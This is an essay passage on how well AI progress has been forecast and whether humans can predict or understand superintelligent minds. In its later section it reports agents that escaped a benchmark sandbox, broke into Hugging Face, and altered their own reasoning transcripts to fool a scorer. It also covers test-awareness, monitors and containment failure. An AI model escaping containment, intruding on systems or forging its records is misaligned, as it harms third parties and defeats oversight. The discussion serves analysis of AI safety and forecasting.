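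In the summer of 2026, a few months before AI solved a Millennium problem, top human and AI forecasters still gave it only a 5 percent chance of doing so that year (Scott Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new insights.

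Events with a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty, so this alone proves little. Nearly all the errors ran in the same direction, which is more telling, but they are not independent. If AI in general improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. The record may therefore reflect one large surprise about the pace of AI rather than many separate ones.

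### How to extrapolate a test score

Other forecasters were, as a group, almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzed forecasts by 421 people. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, made in August 2025, was lower than their median for the end of 2025.

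Todd gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the old one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as one from 10 to 20 percent.

A score can't keep doubling up to 100 percent, so one way to extrapolate it is to use the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. When Epoch AI's forecasters began, the best score was 2 percent, which gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. A score of 40.7 percent gives odds of about 0.69, some 34 times as high. Another 34-fold rise in 2026 would bring the odds to 23 and the score to 96 percent, which is close to what happened.

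However, OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the starting score to 24 percent. From that starting point, the odds rose only about twofold in 2025, and the same calculation gives 60 percent for the end of 2026. Both versions use real scores from the same test and a reasonable rule, so people who agree that a trend will continue can still arrive at very different forecasts.

The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis were less accurate on questions that weren't about the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

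Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail there. Specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they too underestimated AI. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, had already warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions, but short-term forecasts of AI have missed as well.

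The results depend on which forecasts are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one was right. In the other four, the forecasters expected too much too soon. Elon Musk, for example, said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected it to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

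These results are compatible with Todd's. The four failed predictions were about AI outdoing people in general or taking over whole kinds of work, while the forecasts that were too cautious were mostly about test scores and revenue.

Prominent sceptics have done badly too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the blogger Dan Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue grew by 22 percent the next year. In 2022 Luu had found that futurists, including Kurzweil, were generally wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning.

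### Where scenario writers stop

Some writers have gone beyond projecting trends in numbers and tried to describe the world that would go with them. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the years ahead. He had meant to continue to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) and beyond. Four years later, when he introduced the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, he admitted that he had "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

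Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical forecasts in the 2021 story mostly held up. Kokotajlo had predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they worked, and had roughly estimated how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. His political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. AI propaganda did not surge as much as he had feared, and the internet did not split into separate ideological networks.

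The newer scenario continues past the point where he had stopped. In it, AI systems that write code speed up AI research in 2027, with AI passing the human level around the middle of that year and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. Alexander, who helped write it, summarised the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and added that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

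*AI 2027* is based on trends, wargames and expert advice, among other things. It describes the part up to 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because from 2027 AI increasingly speeds up its own development and extending the old trends is no longer enough. It compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, with even less past experience to draw on. It still calls the attempt worthwhile, and notes that armies also plan for wars that may never happen. Writing out a whole story can raise questions that nobody had considered, and readers can later check the concrete predictions.

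Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. On a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario had scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent.

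METR's time horizon shows how hard even this kind of grading can be. Progress was at 66 percent of the predicted pace when measured against the curve on the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error, but at 104 percent when measured against a central forecast from their model.

At 65 percent of the original pace, the scenario's rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The first calculation extrapolates across the change in causes that a singularity would bring, because it applies a speed measured mostly while people did the research to a period when AI would do it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagree about that later period. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast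 was full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was full automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years later.

Nardo thinks forecasts of AI are becoming less precise because its course depends increasingly on politics, economics and culture. For example, in *AI 2027*, China brings its AI companies together by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete independently. Kokotajlo's 2021 story gave a single course of events, while his team's later work gives wide ranges of dates and treats political responses as outside the model. This might mean that a prediction horizon is getting closer, or that the forecasters have become more careful about stating their uncertainty.

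Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He seems to have meant that the process was already under way, not that the future could no longer be foreseen, as with Vinge's wall across the future, since he went on to make forecasts. He expected 2026 to bring AI systems that could find new insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the physical world. The first forecast came true in mathematics.

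### Are these disagreements about history?

People looking at the same record still expect very different things. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini say they think this is because the disagreement is mostly not about technology. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They argue that the two camps disagree on whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how we would recognise it, how far into the past and future a technological forecast should reach, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove any answer to these questions.

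One account traces the transformationalist side back to the American historian Henry Adams, who concluded in 1909 from the doubling rate of coal extraction that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a sceptic, models change with S-shaped curves. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent, but it is now around 92 percent in the United States. Both men trusted that history follows a certain kind of curve, which they could not confirm from the data they had.

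Epoch AI's results fit part of this argument. Forecasters who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted higher AI test scores for 2025 than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. So a year of results did little to settle who was right about the longer term. The comparison was weak, though, because few real sceptics took part. Nine in ten of all the forecasters expected such machines by 2040.

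Epoch AI also describes a disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. They differ on one crucial point, which is how much test scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Evidence can inform this part of the dispute, because people can check whether systems with high scores can do the work the tests are meant to represent.

There is now evidence on some of the doubts that Fisher and Severini report. Margaret Boden, a philosopher whom they count as a strong sceptic, thought that the obstacles facing AI at the time made long-term predictions pointless. AI scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, have since risen from 2 to 94 percent. These scores don't settle whether machines really understand mathematics, but forecasting the effects of AI may only require knowing what it can do.

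The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that when there is no good information about the right outcome, AI has to learn from what people do in similar situations, and so will not do better than they do. The most striking advances have come where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. It is harder to check whether a manager made the right decision, so those advances do little to show whether AI will overtake people at making such decisions.

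Fisher and Severini also point out that a forecast can affect whether it comes true. If governments and companies believe AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to try to build it first, which makes it more likely to arrive.

### The near side of the transition

Every forecast that anyone has been able to score concerns events before minds smarter than humans drive progress. A forecaster could be wrong about the date of a singularity and right about the world after it, or the other way round. Hanson's growth modes, for example, did better on growth rates than on timing.

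Todd predicted that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and more computation for each answer, would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. This supports extrapolation for as long as the same sources drive progress, but the success of such forecasts doesn't automatically carry over to a period when AI does the research.

The tests also cannot measure progress beyond a perfect score. Only 6 percent of FrontierMath's problems remain unsolved, and a mind that could solve them all would score 100 percent whether it was slightly or vastly better than human mathematicians. Harder tests can extend the measurements for a while, as long as people can still write the problems and check the answers.

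Many questions about the world after a singularity concern politics, culture and the economy, where the record so far is weaker. People making decisions also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if they took a particular step. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results, which they cannot do with the arrival of superintelligence.

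## Must a predictor be as intelligent as what it predicts?

If predicting a mind takes a mind at least as capable, people could not foresee what a superintelligence would do after a singularity, however much data they collected or however well they had forecast AI before. This purely logical argument is sound for the superintelligence's exact actions, but it fails for the results of those actions.

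### What follows from being outplayed

LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry in the wiki of a discussion site, gives a short version. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you are not. For chess, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play as well as that player, by making the predicted moves.
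2. We cannot play as well as that player.
3. So we cannot predict every move of that player.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and for a game like chess both premises are hard to deny. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI theory, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it play better than they did.

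The condition about perfect play matters because in some games, more skill gives no advantage beyond a certain point. Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies.

The rule also covers only prediction without a machine's help. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person who managed one a minute would need some 380 years to reproduce one second of its calculations. Running a second copy of the program would be much faster, but a copy of a superintelligence is itself a superintelligence, so nobody could use this method before one existed.

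The word "every" limits the argument too. A beginner can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and anyone can predict a superintelligence's answer to two plus two.

Vinge's Principle applies to machines as well as humans. In an intelligence explosion, each machine would have to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what that successor would do. So if sensible design required exact prediction, a superintelligence would be as unable as we are to design a machine smarter than itself.

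If we replace the moves in the first premise with the result, it becomes the claim that anyone who could predict that a better player will win could play as well as that player. This is false, because beginners know they will lose to a strong chess program.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals. For example, we can't predict the moves that Stockfish 17, a modern chess program, will make against us, but we can easily predict that it will win. Being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure of the result is called Vingean uncertainty.

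### The same moves, a different winner

It may seem odd that anyone could know how a chess game will end without knowing its moves, since chess involves no chance or hidden information and the moves completely determine the result.

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and it has 20 legal moves. You have no idea which it will choose, so you give each one a 5 percent chance. These probabilities are uninformative but well calibrated, because if you did the same every time it had 20 moves, the moves you rated at 5 percent would be played 5 percent of the time.

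RandomBlue is a hypothetical player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. Your prediction for the next move is the same for both players, 5 percent for each possible move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

To see how both beliefs can be reasonable, simplify the game. Say that exactly one of the 20 moves is good, the other 19 lose, and you can't tell which is which. Deep Blue always finds the good one. For either player, the chance of choosing well is

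*P*(good) = Σ *P*(*m*) · *P*(good | *m*),

where the sum runs over the 20 moves, *P*(*m*) is the chance that the player makes move *m*, and *P*(good | *m*) is the chance that *m* is good, given that this player has chosen it. The first factor is 1/20 for both players. The second is 1 for Deep Blue, because its choosing a move shows that the move is good. For RandomBlue it is only 1/20, because a random choice tells you nothing about the move.

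| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Your probability for each move | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the chosen move is good | 100% | 5% |
| Chance of three good moves in a row | 100% | 1 in 8,000 |

So your beliefs about the moves leave out how each player's choice depends on facts about chess that you haven't worked out. Those facts follow from rules you know, but you cannot compute every consequence of the rules. A reasoner who could would know the good move and give it a probability of 100 percent. RandomBlue, using those probabilities, would then play as well as Deep Blue.

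You should also react in opposite ways to the two players' surprising moves. If Deep Blue gives up its queen for no visible reason, you should suspect that the move has an advantage you missed, but if RandomBlue does the same, you can probably take the queen and win sooner. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises*, republished on LessWrong, makes this point, describing the unpredictability of intelligence as "not at all like noise or randomness".

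Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, also from 2008, asks what it means for a poor chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than another grandmaster, Mr. G. The poor player would guess the same next move for both, the move that looks best to a poor player. The belief affects only the prediction that Kasparov will win, which the game can prove wrong.

A commenter on a later repost of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins, which are not intelligent, also give predictable results from unpredictable steps. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but over many tosses the share of heads will be close to half. The objection is correct in that a predictable result doesn't prove there is a mind behind it. But an intelligent agent's results are predictable for a different reason. Coin tosses average out, and later tosses do nothing to make up for a run of heads. A friend driving you to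 the airport will take another road if the usual one is closed, so you can expect to arrive even if you don't know the route.

### Attempts to extend the limit

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy turned the argument from superior intelligence into a formal proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know its final goals.

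He conceded that statistical predictions can still beat chance, and that Deep Blue's developers could foresee that it would try to win. He also accepted instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He cited work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells step by step. For some of these, the exact pattern can be found only by running every step, but a coarser program can reproduce the large-scale behaviour.

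Yampolskiy nevertheless concluded that unpredictability will always make a 100 percent safe AI impossible. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because it covers exact actions, and safety depends on what happens to people. But he also argued that many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them do harm along the way. The passenger who knows that she will reach the airport doesn't know whether her friend will run a red light. This problem is easy to miss in chess, where only the result counts. A player who knows that she will lose to Stockfish still has little basis for predicting whether her bishop will survive the game.

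His rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence is less convincing. A weak chess player who makes the same guesses about Kasparov and Mr. G may be about equally surprised by both. The list of legal moves in chess also limits how uncertain an honest predictor can be, and the real world has no such list.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, suspect a deeper paradox. Intelligence depends heavily on the ability to predict, they argue, so if a duller system can easily predict another one, the other is perhaps not so intelligent. They try to show that no simple method could tell with certainty whether a highly intelligent AI would keep to acceptable outcomes. Their argument has two premises:

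1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a simple method could predict with certainty that an AI would keep to acceptable outcomes, a sufficiently intelligent AI could apply the method to its own deliberation.

So there is no such method. The first premise rests on the intuition that you have to weigh the reasons before you know what you will decide. Someone with a complete record of your brain states might predict whether you will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but working it out would take far more computation than making the choice. The second premise assumes that the method is simpler than the AI. The argument might not rule out a predictor more complex than the AI, provided it wasn't itself a general intelligence that someone would have to predict. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such a "stupid but complex" predictor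 purely hypothetical.

The argument is open to some doubt even for certainties. A programmer can ensure that a chess program never plays an illegal move, by having it choose from a list of legal ones, without being able to predict any of its moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a chess program never deliberates about whether to break the rules, whereas a general intelligence could deliberate about almost anything.

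They concede that the argument fails for probabilities. A person can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So if the argument works, it rules out proof that an AI is safe, but not good evidence that it is. They reply that with human survival at stake, a probability is worth little unless its margin of error can be proved. That may be a reasonable standard for deciding whether to switch on a machine, but it is far too strict a standard for useful knowledge, since almost no knowledge about the future would meet it.

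Their other reply uses the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, which they take to mean that whatever controls a system must share its structure. A safety test for a superintelligence would then have to be as complex as the superintelligence, and perhaps as dangerous. That requirement is too strong. A thermostat is vastly simpler than the air in a room, but it can keep the room warm because it needs to track only the temperature. The theorem doesn't settle the open question of whether anything about a superintelligence is as easy to track and as informative.

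In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it is safe to run. If such a checker existed, we could add to any program an instruction to harm people once it finishes, and the checker's verdict would reveal whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed that no method can determine this for every program. The result would hold even if the checker were much smarter than the programs. But as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the same reasoning shows that no method can recognise every program that behaves like a calculator, and people still build reliable calculators.

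### Does anyone know the goal?

*Belief in Intelligence* states that the passenger has to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get her there, and knows the city. Chess programs meet the corresponding conditions very well because their goal is to win, their strength is recorded, and the rules stay the same from game to game.

In the best part of their essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attack the first condition by asking what it means to know what an AI wants, which people say is enough to predict its behaviour. If an AI's goal is just a summary of what it tends to do, they argue, then using the goal to predict its behaviour is circular. If the AI acquires the goal in training, its developers may not know which goal it acquired. If programmers write the goal in directly, they do know it, but the most promising systems today don't work that way.

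Their example of the second case is a robot that people train to find a red square in a labyrinth. It seems to have learned to solve labyrinths. But when someone gives it red paint, it paints the floor, because it had actually learned to prefer red ground. Both goals had produced the same behaviour throughout training.

Inferring future behavior from past behavior is not necessarily circular. If a driver has taken a hundred passengers to the airport, we can reasonably infer that he will take the next one there too. This is ordinary extrapolation, and it can fail if the next case is different. For a superintelligence the difference could be enormous, since it would have options that no earlier system had, just as the robot had new options once it got the paint.

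Developers can look beyond past behaviour for evidence of a goal. For example, many current models write out their reasoning, which people or other programs can read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

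The same incident shows how such evidence can mislead. Investigators from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had researched ways to alter those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. The agents had altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, and METR could not rule out better forgeries it had missed. As far as Henry could tell from the reports, nobody had examined the main model's internal activity, and the investigators could no longer question the model.

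Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that written reasoning may become less useful because, as models grow more capable, they can do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey is on the team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside its Claude models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An observer who relies on what models write may therefore know less about the aims of the smarter ones.

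The alternative is to read the internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but that has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. So no developer understands a leading model well enough to read off its goal, as Deep Blue's programmers could from their own code.

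Researchers have made more progress with partial readings. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A closer reconstruction means that the description carried more information about the activity. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings. Separately, AI investigators with the tool were better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

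However, the training directly rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Knowing what a model believes at one moment is also not enough to know what it would pursue with far more power. The finding about Opus 4.6 makes this harder to learn by testing, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently outside the test.

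As of December 2026, developers can sometimes detect what a model is trying to do, but they can't state its goals nearly as confidently as a chess player can say that Stockfish is trying to win. They could in principle get better at this, since recognising an aim doesn't require the skill to achieve it.

### How much competence the prediction needs

The competence condition requires an agent to be competent relative to the obstacles it faces, so a superintelligence doesn't meet it automatically. Deep Blue would beat almost anyone, but it beat Kasparov by only 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Before each of the six games, a spectator who knew exactly what both players wanted would still have had good reason to doubt who would win. If there were several superintelligences with conflicting goals, human observers would be in the same position, unable to predict either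 the moves or the winner.

An outcome that takes many steps to reach is also predictable only if the agent rarely fails or can correct its failures. In the simplified game above, a player that finds the good move 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of getting through three turns, but only about a 1.5 percent chance of getting through 40. The game exaggerates the problem because it doesn't let the player recover from a mistake, as real agents often can.

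Some goals may be out of reach for any mind. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out an argument that even a superintelligence would have a prediction horizon, so that beyond some point greater intelligence brings little extra benefit. If its plan depended on the weather on a particular day a year from now, and it couldn't control the weather, it would be in little better a position than we are. From this we can infer that some plans would still fail after a singularity.

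An AI can be unpredictable without being competent, so strange behaviour is no reason to expect it to succeed. Yudkowsky noted that a program that searches among options people rarely consider may surprise them even if it is less capable than they are overall.

### When the rules are not fixed

A novice who plays a chess program can't imagine every move it might make, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the pieces over. This confidence depends on the program staying within the game. Yudkowsky imagined a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The rules of tic-tac-toe are simple, but any computer that plays it is part of a much more complicated world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also started inside a test that was supposed to contain them.

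He called an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win in a way that we didn't imagine and wouldn't recognise as a solution even if we saw it in advance. His example is an 11th-century householder who wants to keep cool. The householder would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but he wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work.

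How often a superintelligence could surprise us like this depends on the domain. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, no matter who tries. We understand human psychology much less well, and people keep discovering unexpected ways to influence one another. *Unpredictability of AI* also quotes a general reason for caution from Arbital, which is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, and it would be remarkable if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of nature.

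But strong uncontainability doesn't by itself make outcomes unpredictable. If the householder is told that someone from the far future wants his house to be cool and is very good at cooling houses, he can predict that the house will be cool without understanding the drawing. New facts and methods make the agent more likely to succeed.

A householder can predict the temperature that a cooling machine will produce, but not everything else that comes with the machine. Knowing that the goal is a cool house wouldn't lead him to expect power stations. Chess is different because a player who knows who will win knows nearly all that matters about the game.

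## Could humans understand minds far more capable than their own?

A chess player who doesn't foresee the winning move can often understand it once the winner explains it. Vinge thought that people could not understand the world after a singularity even with an explanation. In an interview with Lightspeed, a science fiction magazine, he imagined bringing Mark Twain into the 21st century. Twain would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish, and Vinge argued that superhuman minds would put us in the goldfish's position.

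If he was right, Vingean uncertainty would be of little help. A passenger who doesn't know the route can still expect to reach the airport because she understands what her friend is trying to do. A goldfish could not form that expectation because it has no notion of an airport.

### Goldfish, insects and airliners

In a 1998 discussion he organized of Vinge's idea, Hanson objected that the goldfish analogy relies on a single ladder of intelligence, on which no creature can understand one much higher up. He thought that understanding another mind depends mainly on whether you can think abstractly at all, and on how much you know about minds in general. Humans can think abstractly, which goldfish apparently can't, and they have a general language for teaching one another new concepts.

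Hanson admitted that understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts nobody has yet developed. But he saw little reason why people couldn't develop those concepts or have someone explain them, and pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

His argument shows that the gap between goldfish and humans is a poor guide to the gap between humans and superhumans. It doesn't show that general language is the last such threshold, since a creature below another one might have no way of noticing it. One of his examples also relies on a very broad sense of "understand". He wrote that some really stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if we explain it in enough detail. A payroll program can apply tax law once a programmer has spelled it out, but most people would not say that it understands taxation.

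The choice of animal matters too. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge compared people with rabbits, robins and chimpanzees to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool. Chimpanzees understand us much better than goldfish do, and can tell a person who won't give them food from one who can't.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list discussion that followed, argued that even insects, which probably understand nothing in our sense, have instincts that contain a model of the world. We can then ask how well that model applies to humans. A butterfly treats any large animal as a possible threat, which works fairly well because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around us with equally simple models. Finney concluded that we might predict simple things about posthumans, at the level of detail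 we can grasp, without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

However, insects acquired these models by natural selection, over many generations in which the ones with worse models died. Humanity may not get that many tries. The models also leave out most of what people do to insects. For example, an instinct for avoiding large animals did not protect the Rocky Mountain locust from farming. The locust swarmed over the American plains in the 1870s and had died out by the early 1900s, probably because settlers ploughed and irrigated the valleys where it bred.

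Damien Sullivan, another participant, argued that people already live with things that exceed any individual's understanding. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. The head of a large company has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on more work than any one person could do. Hanson likewise thought that individuals can handle only limited complexity, but that humanity as a whole does not have this limit.

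A group can share the work of understanding something only if it can be divided into parts that individuals can understand. An airliner is an encouraging example partly because people designed it for other people to work on. The engineer who fits the engine to the wing needs to know its weight, thrust and connections, but can leave the turbine blades to someone else. Today's AI models are trained instead of assembled from specified parts, and researchers who have tried to explain their mechanisms completely have found it difficult.

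### What Vinge conceded

Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but he did not concede. He suggested that higher technologies might allow styles of thought radically different from ours, and Hanson agreed that this was possible. Vinge also acknowledged that several of his reasons relied on analogies between superhuman minds and distributed computer systems, so they depended on what such minds turned out to be like.

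He then described a kind of superhuman that people might understand fairly well. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably small compared with the unconscious part. A superhuman might have a self-aware part no deeper than ours but a vastly larger unconscious that correlated huge amounts of information. It would seem like a person with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'".

We might get on with a far more capable mind much as we do with an expert who has excellent hunches. It could tell us what it wanted and what it had decided. But if it could not put into words the processing behind its decisions, we could not learn how it reached them by talking with it.

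Hanson wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Hanson thought the main dispute was now about speed. Most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world we would find very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

Vinge also said that if the transition were slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". That makes sense only if such speculation can sometimes be right. But the exchange did not change his mind. In a 2008 conversation published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he used the goldfish analogy again and said he was probably more convinced than most people that we can't see past the event horizon.

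### Closed minds and universal explainers

Philosophers have argued about a similar limit for other reasons. In 1989 the British philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn thought people have such limits too, and argued that they can't understand how brains produce consciousness. In his view the process need not be magical, and a different sort of mind might understand it easily.

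The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, whereas people can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. His objection is much like Hanson's reply to the goldfish comparison and has the same weakness, because we wouldn't notice if there were questions we were unable to ask.

The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. Part of his case is that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. If thinking is a kind of computation, a superior mind differs from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add both with machines. He regards the idea that some minds could understand things we never could, even with such help,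 as an appeal to the supernatural.

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about what is universal in the human mind. A phone locked to a calculator app contains a universal processor, but its owner can't use it to play chess. Our ways of forming concepts could be limited in the same way, even if our brains are universal computers. Deutsch's argument therefore requires the mind's software to be general as well as its hardware. The best evidence for this is that a species of hunter-gatherers came to understand quantum mechanics, which was of no use to its ancestors. This strongly suggests that we can understand far more than our ancestors needed to, but there could still be things we can't understand.

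Running a program is also different from understanding it. A clerk with unlimited paper and patience could work through every step of a superintelligence's program without knowing what any of it meant, just as a child can do long division by rote.

Even if Deutsch is right that humans could understand such minds "with enough time and memory", one lifetime may not be enough. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list message from July 1998, sides with the optimists in holding that superior minds would be understandable in principle, and eventually in detail, but adds that the detailed understanding might be out of date by the time it arrived. The message compares us to an old computer chip trying to break codes that a much newer chip changes every day.

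### Learning from the proofs of 2026

In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky complained in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that people were either discussing the workings of a specific AI or "battling analogies", which could never settle anything. At the time, no AI had produced important results that experts struggled to follow, but AI has since done so in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the zeros of a function encoding the prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from some easily described ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof existed only as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every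 step.

The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted by Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). So within about a day, people knew that the hypothesis was true, but almost nobody knew why. Reading the code at one line a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would take 97 years.

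Much of that length may be unnecessary. If someone cut the code to 76,000 lines, reading it at the same pace would take 158 days. Shorter code isn't always easier to read, since each line may do more, but a reader could at least finish it.

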